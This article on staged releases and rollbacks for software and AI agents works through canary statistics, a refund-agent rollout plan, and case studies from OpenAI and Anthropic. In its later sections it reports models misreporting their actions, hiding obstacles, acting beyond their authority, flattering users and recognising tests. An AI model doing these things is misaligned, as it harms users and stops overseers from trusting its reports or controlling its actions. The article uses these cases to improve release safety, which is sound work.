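Amazon requires a minimum amount of traffic before a rollout continues. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes an example in which the system waits for at least 100 requests to a particular function. A minimum like this mainly ensures that the new code has run at all. By the formula above, 100 requests have a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects 3 percent of requests, but only a 10 percent chance of revealing one that affects 1 in 1,000.

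All of this assumes that the canary's tasks are a random sample of the full workload. If a fault affects only customers who pay in yen and the canary serves only German customers, no number of conversations will reveal it.

A wrong payment stands out because the old version never made one. Most measures have a background rate, and then the shop has to compare two rates. Say the old version leaves 5 percent of customers without an answer and the new one leaves 6 percent. The standard approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group is

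$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.94)}{(0.06-0.05)^2} \approx 8{,}150$$

The second bracket in the numerator represents the random variation in the two measured rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With 500 conversations in each group, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

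Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed. Fewer than 100 conversations per group are enough to detect a jump in the failure rate from 5 to 20 percent, but detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 percent takes about 31,000 per group. A canary therefore catches large increases easily but often misses slight ones. Ten releases that each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point could all pass a modest canary, and together they would double the rate from 5 to 10 percent.

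Operators know that their smallest rollout stages provide weak evidence. Meta lets service owners skip a check when the canary is too small to support a conclusion. arc42, a reference on software architecture, warns that a tiny canary leads the analysis to mistake noise for a signal. Stripe's job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform* lists extending anomaly detection to earlier stages as current work.

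### False alarms and repeated looks

Even a good check can produce mostly false alarms if most releases are fine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are faulty, and a check flags 80 percent of the faulty ones and 5 percent of the others. It will flag 16 faulty releases and 49 good ones, so about three out of four alarms will be false. After a year of this, an engineer has good reason to override the next alarm, even though it may be correct.

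KL and colleagues report that when most of a check's alarms were false, engineers at Meta stopped investigating them, and some asked to have the check deleted. Each false alarm also paused or reversed a good release while others queued behind it. Some checks were accurate when engineers wrote them but became unreliable as the service changed.

Adding more metrics makes false alarms more likely. If Stripe's 55,000 metrics each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be about 2,750 false alarms at every stage. Even if the chance were one in a million per metric, and the metrics were independent, about one stage in 19 would have a false alarm. A system that monitors so many metrics must require very strong evidence from each, which makes it less sensitive to small faults in any one of them.

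Looking repeatedly at the same measure has a similar effect. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the operator runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose that the shop instead compares the running totals ten times at equal intervals and rolls back the first time the difference passes the 5 percent threshold. If the two versions are equally good, the chance of a false alarm at some point is about 19 percent. Random variation has ten opportunities to cross the line, and one crossing is enough. (Ten entirely separate samples would give 40 percent. The figure is lower here because each look shares most of its data with the one before.)

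The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of looks. With ten looks, each one must meet a threshold of 0.5 percent, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. This requires a larger canary. The comparison of 5 and 6 percent now needs nearly 14,000 conversations per group to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the last look. More efficient corrections exist, and researchers have applied some of them to updates that agents write themselves.

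An operator may reasonably accept extra false alarms, since an unnecessary rollback often wastes only a few hours. Repeating a failed check until it passes is more dangerous. If a check catches a certain fault 80 percent of the time, and the operator runs it up to five times on fresh data and accepts any pass, the faulty version gets through with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67 percent.

### Where ordinary software can do without an approver

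Automated release works well for ordinary software when failures are frequent, quick to appear, measured and reversible. The arithmetic above shows why frequency matters, and why a method that suits Meta may not suit a company with a thousandth of its traffic. A small company can still rely on a canary to catch crashes that affect one request in 20.

Failures also have to appear within the bake time to be caught. Meta uses bake times of around eight hours for some command-line tools because people use them so rarely, and KL and colleagues describe "slow burns" that become visible only after hours of traffic. Waiting longer can also make results worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) simulated models that make predictions about changing data, where a canary can compare an old and a retrained model only after the correct answers arrive. When retraining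 was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. This was probably because an outdated model stayed in use while the canary gathered evidence. That assumption about retraining is extreme, and the simulation counted every error as equally bad, so the result doesn't justify skipping a canary for an agent that handles money.

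Someone must also have chosen a measure that the failure affects. Meta gives every new service default checks on such things as processor use, memory, crashes and errors, none of which would detect an undeserved refund. KL and colleagues found that most owners never changed these defaults. The defaults catch many problems, but Grubic and colleagues report that application-specific measures still accounted for a significant share of failed health checks.

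Changing a single number can make a release unsafe to roll back. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes servers that send each other a regular signal and close the connection if none arrives for five seconds. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers on the old version drop their connections to servers on the new one during a staged rollout. A gradual rollback also mixes the two versions, so it causes the same fault. AWS therefore verifies that each deployment is safe to roll forward and back. Before a change reaches real customers, Stripe checks that it can be undone.

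Stored data needs similar care. When a service at Meta moves to a new database, engineers commonly have it write new data to both databases but keep reading from the old one during the move. If the new version fails, they can restore the old code and delete the new database without losing any data. Emails and payments that have already gone out, like the shop's mistaken refunds, need a correcting transaction instead, and paddo points out that engineers have to write the code for it in advance.

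## A release pipeline built for AI agents

Meta's default health checks would miss an agent that pays undeserved refunds, because the agent still replies promptly and its servers show no faults. A release pipeline for agents therefore has to check the agent's decisions as well as its servers.

AWS has published a design for an AI agent release pipeline in its Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommended practices for companies that build agents on its cloud. AWS reports no trials or failure rates to show that the pipeline works, and many of the steps use a product that AWS sells. Two research projects have tested similar designs, one on a simulated robot arm and one on a commercial chat agent, and their results give some idea of which steps help.

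### Recording every part

Suppose the shop wants to release the sentence that tells the refund agent to pay without asking for proof when a parcel is more than ten days late. AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends a full change history for instructions, tool permissions and "decision boundaries", such as the largest refund the agent can issue alone. Each version should have a number, an author, a description of the change and a link to its test results.

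AWS keeps instructions in one product and suggests a separate store for permissions and limits. An operator who restores only the instructions could end up with old instructions and new tools. AWS lists such mismatches among the faults teams discover when their first rollback attempt comes during an incident. The shop can avoid them by listing the exact version of all six parts in one release record and always restoring everything in it. The record should include the model too. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that hosted models may change without notice and recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision.

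AWS also recommends that a team mark one version as known to be good, the *baseline*, and roll back to it rather than to the previous version. If the shop released one change on Monday and another on Tuesday, and refunds jumped on Wednesday, going back to Monday's version might not remove the fault.

### Tests when the output varies

An agent can answer the same message differently on different runs, so a test can't compare its reply word for word with a stored answer. AWS's *Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends four layers of tests. Unit tests check single components, such as the code that calls the refund tool. Integration tests connect the agent to real tools in an environment without customers. End-to-end tests run whole conversations and assess the meaning of the result. Shadow tests use live messages.

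Because the agent's behavior varies between runs, passing a test once is also weak evidence that a new version works. If the new version pays the wrong amount in 10 percent of runs of a test conversation, one run has a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault, while 20 runs have an 88 percent chance. Payments are at least easy to check, since software can compare the amount paid with the amount due.

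Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, describes 257 test runs on a commercial chat agent over about three months. One layer of tests asks known questions, a second asks follow-up questions that change the subject, and a third uses a language model to play customers who want to get something done. The release rule has three verdicts:

- *Promote* if the agent meets every threshold.
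- *Hold* if it misses some thresholds but passes at least 60 percent of the tests.
- *Rollback*, which here means blocking the release, if it passes fewer than 60 percent.

Under the pipeline's rules, a release needs "promote" from every layer, any "rollback" blocks it, and a person examines the remaining cases. In practice, Maiorano automated only the gate based on known questions. People received the other results and made the decision.

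The automated layer was also the most lenient. It held 29 of 83 runs and never blocked one, while the simulated customers blocked 7 of 21 runs, held 13 and promoted one. In a typical failure, a simulated customer asked which option scored highest and then told the agent to apply it. The agent answered the question correctly but pointed to the settings panel instead of making the change, an error that a test of single answers can't detect.

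Making the simulated customers an automated gate would not have been a simple fix, because their verdicts were noisy. Nine runs on 12 May 2026 had pass rates between 57 and 70 percent, a range wide enough to produce both a "rollback" and the only "promote". With about 108 conversations per run, an unchanged agent with a true pass rate of 63 percent could easily score anywhere from 54 to 72 percent, so the one promotion may have been luck. Repeating each run several times would help, and a full run cost only 17 cents and took 12 minutes.

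### When a model grades the agent

Staff at the shop can't read 1,000 conversations a day, so a second language model has to grade most of them. This judge also needs testing. When Gupta and colleagues first wrote instructions for Nubank's judges, one model gave the same verdict on every test conversation. Another check was right 69 percent of the time, less than the 78 percent it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Tuning raised its accuracy to 89 percent, but the test set had only about 27 conversations.

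Some of the disagreement between the judge and human raters comes from the question itself, which people also answer differently. Maiorano's judge agreed with one rater in 80 percent of 60 cases and with the other in 73 percent, but the two raters agreed with each other in only 83 percent.

A judge's errors make a bad version look more like a good one. Suppose that the agent truly fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and that the judge catches a share $s$ of the failures but also wrongly fails a share $f$ of the good conversations. The measured failure rate is

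$$ps + (1-p)f$$

If the judge catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly fails 10 percent of good conversations, the measured failure rate rises only from 13.5 to 17 percent when the true rate rises from 5 to 10 percent. The shop would then need about 1,650 conversations per group to detect the change reliably, according to the formula used for Meta's canaries, instead of about 430 with a perfect judge.

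More conversations won't help if the judge is biased towards one version, for instance because it gives longer replies higher scores. Maiorano also notes that his judge and his agent both used Google's Gemini models, which may miss the same kinds of error. He adds that the provider could have updated the judge during the study, which can change the scores even when the agent hasn't changed. He recommends regularly regrading a fixed set of conversations to detect this. The shop could do so weekly with 200 conversations that staff have already graded, and suspend automatic promotion if the judge's agreement with staff falls.

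The test set also needs maintenance. AWS warns that if nobody updates it, agents keep passing while real failures go undetected. Several regressions in Anthropic's Claude passed the company's own checks in 2025 and 2026.

### Shadow runs and the first customers

For a shadow run, the shop replaces the new version's refund tool with one that records the intended payment and returns a normal confirmation. The shop also needs a safeguard against mistakes in this setup. For example, Maiorano's customer simulator stops if its database address points to the live system.

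The best evidence for shadow runs comes from robotics. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. A new version of a skill passes through seven stages: registration, compatibility checks, isolated tests, a shadow run, activation, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback. The initial screening blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. Of the regressions that the later tests found, 40 percent appeared only in the shadow run, including every case of unstable retrying, which depended on live timing.

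The overall results after six rounds of upgrades were less flattering than the paper suggests:

| Approach | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Seven-stage pipeline | 67.4% | 0% |
| Install every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% |

The pipeline prevented unsafe activations, but it kept only about a quarter of the average gain from upgrading, and that remaining gain was within the noise. In another experiment it caught every faulty version but apparently rejected 54 to 64 percent of the good ones. (The paper labels this figure "false accept rate", but its explanation describes rejections.) A pipeline that rejected nearly everything would also prevent unsafe activations. The study was entirely in simulation, with faults that the researchers had planted, so it supports shadow runs in principle but doesn't indicate how many faults one would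 catch in a refund agent.

After the shadow run, AWS recommends giving the new version 5 to 10 percent of traffic and promoting it when the quality measures show no problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the same share, monitored for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to catch badly formatted replies, but not undeserved refunds.

The shop also has to keep each conversation on one version. If a customer's second message went to a different version, that version might have to continue from a refusal or a promise it would not have made. Assigning each customer to one version for the whole trial is better still, because a customer whom the old version refuses could otherwise open a new chat and try again with the new one.

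*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests limiting which tools a canary can use, how many calls it can make and how much it can spend, as well as its share of traffic. According to the paper, a shadow run or approval of each action is more suitable for an agent that changes records than a canary that acts freely.

### Which changes need a person

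AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers. Minor wording changes need only automated checks. New tool integrations and structural changes to the instructions also need a colleague's review. Changes that give the agent more autonomy, add a new kind of tool, introduce a new model or alter the guardrails need approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. The automated checks run first, so reviewers never spend time on a version that fails them.

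This is close to the risk-based approval that the evidence from banks and Amazon supports, but a risky change could be put in too low a tier. The late-parcel sentence is only one line, so a busy engineer might put it in the lowest tier, even though it removes a requirement for proof, which in effect lets the agent give away more money. AWS reserves that tier for edits that "can't materially alter agent behavior", but somebody has to judge whether an edit qualifies before any test has run.

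A more reliable rule is to ask what the change newly allows the agent to do. Ge and colleagues describe AgentRiskBOM, a system that shows how permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies differ between two versions of an agent. It would still miss the late-parcel sentence unless the shop had recorded the proof requirement as a policy.

When an approver doesn't respond, AWS suggests automatically approving low-risk changes after a while and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. The shop should never approve a change that affects payments just because no one responded.

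### Restoring the old version, and its memory

AWS sets a target of restoring the baseline in under five minutes, using an automated workflow that a person or an alarm can start. It recommends rehearsing the procedure every quarter, because a rollback that nobody has run for six months may not work.

Five minutes is a sensible target for restoration, but it counts only the time after someone notices the problem. If nobody notices undeserved refunds for two weeks, the fault lasts two weeks and five minutes. Faster detection would help the shop far more than faster restoration.

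Rollbacks can also fail. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, about 80 percent of them restored a safe working state. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 58 percent if the pipeline had not checked, before activation, that a rollback was possible. In their example, a new grasping skill skips an optional alignment check that the rollback procedure depends on. Nothing looks wrong, because every grasp stays within the force limit.

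The most likely obstacle to rolling back an agent is its memory. Suppose the new version writes "late parcel, no proof needed" in a customer's record. The shop rolls back, but a week later the old version reads the note and pays another claim without proof. AWS omits memory from its list of things to version, although its *Appendix A* includes recovering saved state as a separate practice.

Restoring all memory to its state before the release would erase everything staff and the old version have written since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports this problem in experiments with files, where restoring a saved copy undid the agent's edit but also deleted another person's later work. A better solution is to tag each memory entry with the version that wrote it. After a rollback, the shop can hide the withdrawn version's entries until someone has reviewed them.

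### Actions that a rollback can't reverse

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of action that change the world. A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a later action can bring about an acceptable state. An irreversible, or *final*, action has no compensation, or only one that is too burdensome to carry out. The scheme resembles the "saga" from 1980s database research, which splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step.

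Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A refund fails the last two conditions once it reaches the customer's bank, even if the shop recorded the earlier state in full.

It is hard to classify actions by how reversible they are. Sufi rated 148 tools with suggestions from an AI system, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft list. Another 67 put the tool in a less reversible class than the list did. Published schemes also disagree about messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensable, because a second message can cancel it, while *CoAgent* (2026) treats any external email as impossible to reverse. For the shop, how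 reversible a message is depends on its content. The shop can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo disclosing one customer's address to another. It may also have to honor a refund promised by mistake, as Air Canada found.

Both papers treat completed payments as final, but the shop can choose when a payment becomes final. If the shop holds every refund in a queue for 24 hours, it can cancel any refund during that time, but honest customers wait a day longer.

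*CoAgent* describes how to prepare a reversal in advance. Before acting, each tool saves whatever it will need to undo the action, and it keeps a ready-made script for doing so. Without the saved information, nothing could rebuild a deleted database. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against relying on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs during a failure, since it can get either one wrong.

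Tools also need protection against repeated calls. A model may retry a payment if the first reply is unclear, so Gupta and colleagues require that calling an action tool twice has the same effect as calling it once. The shop can do this by giving each refund a unique number and never paying out twice for the same number. There is little research on these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

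The refund agent's actions could enter the rollout as follows.

| Action | Kind | Remedy | When the new version may first do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No lasting effect | None needed | Shadow run |
| Write a note in a customer's record | Reversible | Hide notes with that version's tag | 5% of traffic |
| Send an ordinary reply | Compensable | Send a correction | 5% |
| Issue store credit | Compensable | Cancel what is unspent, write off the rest | 10% |
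| Pay a refund of up to $50 | Final after a 24-hour hold | Cancel during the hold; later, ask for the money back | 10% |
| Pay a refund of $50 to $200 | Final after a 24-hour hold | Same | 50% |
| Pay a refund over $200 | Final | Ask for the money back | Never; a clerk approves each one |
| Delete a customer's account | Final | None | Never; the agent has no tool for it |

### A rollout plan for the late-parcel sentence

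The plan below assumes 1,000 conversations a day, 40 of which end in a refund for a late parcel. It also assumes the shop needs two weeks to find out whether a parcel really arrived. The thresholds are illustrative, and a shop with different margins would choose others.

| Stage | What the new version may do | Condition for moving on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Act on test accounts | No wrong payment in 20 runs of each payment test; overall score at least equal to the baseline's | Software |
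| Approval | Nothing | Both approvers accept the sentence, the test results and the rollback plan | Technical lead and head of customer service |
| Shadow run, 3 days | Process copies of live messages | A clerk reads every case where the two versions disagree about a refund and finds no unexplained payment | Refunds supervisor |
| 5%, 7 days | Reply to customers and propose refunds, which clerks pay | Clerks reject at most 1 of about 14 late-parcel refunds | Refunds supervisor |
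| 10%, 28 days | Pay refunds of up to $50 after the hold | At most 2 of the first 56 late-parcel refunds prove undeserved | Head of customer service |
| 50%, 28 days | Pay refunds of up to $200 after the hold | At most 8 of the first 280 prove undeserved | Head of customer service |
| Everyone | The same | After 30 days without a rollback, this version becomes the baseline | Technical lead |

The 10 and 50 percent stages each last 28 days, which leaves two weeks to find out whether refunds from the first 14 days were deserved. The sample is small, so even if none of the 56 refunds proved undeserved, the true rate could still be about 5 percent. The plan therefore relies on people checking each early refund and on a daily cap on the late-parcel refunds that the agent pays alone. The cap is $200 at the 10 percent stage and $1,000 at the 50 percent stage, and clerks handle anything beyond it.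 At worst, the agent could pay $33,600 in undeserved late-parcel refunds before the final decision.

Software starts a rollback at once if the new version pays the wrong person, pays twice or reveals another customer's data. If payouts reach the daily cap before noon, it pauses the rollout and alerts the refunds supervisor. Any member of the refunds team can stop the new version without asking, but only the head of customer service can restart it. A rollback then has five steps:

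1. Software sends new conversations to the baseline within five minutes.
2. It removes the withdrawn version's access to the refund tool and passes open conversations to staff, who can see what the agent promised.
3. It freezes refunds still in the 24-hour queue, and a clerk releases the valid ones.
4. It hides memory entries with the withdrawn version's tag.
5. The refunds supervisor goes through the refunds already paid and decides which customers to contact and which losses to accept.

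The shop rehearses all five steps on test accounts before the first customer gets the new version.

Sixty-six days of trials is long for a one-sentence change. The best way to shorten them is to get delivery data from the carrier sooner, since most of the delay comes from waiting to learn which refunds were mistakes. A reworded greeting needs a much shorter trial. After the automated tests, it could run on 10 percent of traffic for two days and then go to everyone, with software deciding at each step whether to proceed.

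## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. GPT-4o was a chat model that mostly replied with text and took few actions on other systems. The case is still relevant to agents because every agent contains a model that someone decided to release, and a model that tends to please people is more dangerous once it can take actions such as issuing refunds. OpenAI also explained in unusual detail why it released the update even though some of its own testers had doubts.

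### What OpenAI checked before launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the main account of the update. Sycophancy here means flattery and excessive agreement. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and then checked that model in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
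|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model helps malicious users, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
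| A/B test | A small group of users gets the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage with the old one's | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. The company also had tests for deception and made-up facts, which it used more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

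### How the training and the A/B test came to share a bias

GPT-4o's training ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward a reply for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

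The A/B test then measured the new model's performance partly by the same buttons. Suppose users have 100 conversations with each version. In 90 of them, the versions are equally good, and each gets 63 thumbs-ups. In the other ten, the user describes a bad plan. The old version points out the flaw and gets three thumbs-ups, while the new version praises the plan and gets nine. The new version wins 72 to 66 because users gave it more thumbs-ups in the ten conversations where its answers were worse.

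A bigger test would not have helped because, as with a biased judge, more data would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong answer. By the formula used earlier for canaries, about 930 conversations per version are enough to reliably detect a difference between 66 and 72 percent. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a test on 0.1 percent of them would have covered half a million people.

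A longer test might have worked better. In that first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user praised for a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up today and regret the plan in three months, but few companies would wait that long to judge an update.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this reward, better use of memory, fresher data and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on the ratings in this way before, despite collecting them for years. OpenAI's first statement describes such ratings as a normal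 part of its training, so perhaps only the form or the weight of the reward was new. In either case, the A/B test could not have revealed a fault that users liked.

The shop with the refund agent could make the same mistake without training any model. If staff rewrite the agent's instructions to raise customer ratings and then judge the canary by those ratings, the late-parcel sentence will score very well, because customers like refunds that require no proof. The shop needs at least one release measure that it didn't use to tune the agent and that doesn't depend on customer satisfaction, such as a check of refunds against the carrier's delivery records.

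### The decision to launch

OpenAI's expert testers call their work "vibe checks". OpenAI had not told them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their complaint was vague, while the scores and the A/B test were good. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update on the testers' subjective impressions alone, but launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

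I would be easy to judge this too harshly in hindsight.

The testers' doubts deserved more weight than a slightly low score on one more test, because the testers were the only check that didn't depend on a list of known faults or on users' approval. Still, "slightly off" doesn't identify a fault, and testers who know the old version well may dislike any change of tone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had voiced similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine.

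### A new prompt in hours and a rollback in a day

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI then monitored early usage and feedback for two days, so in effect most of the bake time came after the full release. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Limiting the update to 5 percent of users for two days would have exposed about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. That would have helped only if somebody read users' complaints, since the A/B test ratings had already looked fine.

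Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT sends to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, whereas AWS's target for restoring an agent is five minutes.

The prompt change was quicker because the same servers kept running the same model and only received different text with each conversation. To restore the old model, OpenAI had to move a huge service's traffic from one model to another, which probably meant loading the old one onto many servers while the rest kept answering users. The company said the rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

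The new prompt was a stopgap. OpenAI said it reduced much of the harm, but the tendency to flatter came from training, and instructions can only partly suppress such a tendency. Changing the prompt also created a new version, and OpenAI does not mention testing it in its account. Releasing a version without tests is a reasonable risk in an emergency if the rollback follows soon, as it did here.

The rollback removed the update's improvements along with its faults, and it couldn't reverse anything users might have already done with ChatGPT's encouragement, such as resigning from a job. OpenAI acknowledged that the withdrawn version had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

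### Whether a feeling should block a release

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and explain even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected few people to notice. Its most important promise was to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

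A veto based on a feeling will also stop good releases. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates are bad, and that testers have doubts about six of the bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. If every doubt is a veto, OpenAI loses 18 good updates to stop six bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than three times as much harm as the loss of a good one. An update that encourages impulsive decisions among 500 million people may well do that much harm, but a reworded greeting in the refund agent clearly doesn't.

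The objection is much weaker if a doubt only delays the release while someone investigates. Staff could ask the testers which replies bothered them, and then write messages in which a user describes a seriously flawed plan. If the old version mentions the flaw 80 percent of the time and the new one 60 percent, about 80 messages per version are enough to detect the difference reliably. This work would take perhaps a day. If each doubt held a release for three days, the 18 good updates would be delayed by a total of 54 days, but all of them would still be released.

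An investigation can also miss the problem. In April 2025 the testers were talking about tone and style, so staff might have tested for the wrong fault, found nothing and launched. Somebody then has to decide whether an unexplained doubt is enough to delay the release, and a company with a launch date will be tempted to say no. It would help to record every doubt and how the release turned out, because a count of objections alone is little evidence of the testers' judgement, just as a low rejection rate is little evidence of an approval board's.

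### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise to block

A later case, this time involving a model meant for agent work, gives some idea of whether OpenAI kept its promise. On 28 September 2026, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas compared with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra:

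- *Honesty about its actions.* It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done.
- *Staying within its authority.* It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

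Both faults would undermine action approval. If a refund agent doesn't stop to ask, the clerk has no chance to review the refund first, and if it misreports its actions, the clerk is checking a false record.

In 2026, poor results on deception helped to stop OpenAI from launching a more capable model, which is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch there. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The 2026 case is weaker evidence about qualitative signals. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, so OpenAI had unfavourable test results as well as any doubts its researchers had. There has been no public repeat of the harder 2025 case, in which the tests looked good and only people had doubts.

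The 2025 reforms may not explain the refusal either, because OpenAI was under other pressures by then. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to its account of Astra's development. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By September, OpenAI also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as people intend, before its own staff could use them. OpenAI also had less to lose by refusing, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month, as Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

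### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. If blocking a model usually causes a delay of that length, the objection about lost releases looks weak, although it isn't public whether the new model is a repaired version of the old one. The block also didn't cover the whole model family. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the new prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the family that customers could already use.

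*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI's report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". A refund agent with this fault might report that it had processed every late-parcel claim without mentioning that the carrier's tracking system was down.

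That looks similar to the first of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the cases differently, since the new regression could be much smaller and the new model may have stayed within its authority. But the public explanations of the September decision describe the failures without giving scores or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

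The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on alignment tests therefore mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores are not enough to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to keep monitoring the model's actions after release.

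### Who decided, and on what evidence

OpenAI has not publicly named the person who approved the GPT-4o update, writing only that "we decided to launch". For GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain explained the decision, but it isn't clear from the press coverage whether she made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. It is not publicly known whether a model that failed on honesty and authority went through this process.

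Outsiders may soon be able to check more of the evidence. The day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor with access to the results for both Astra models could tell whether the standard changed between September and November.

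## Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within about three days, partly because the fault affected most users similarly. Less obvious faults can last much longer. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods, August to September 2025 and March to April 2026, when Claude got worse for some users for weeks. Each period involved three separate faults, and both times users complained before Anthropic's tests could show what was wrong.

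### A routing error that grew after its release

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the 2025 faults. On 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Ordinary requests got worse answers there. At first the error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

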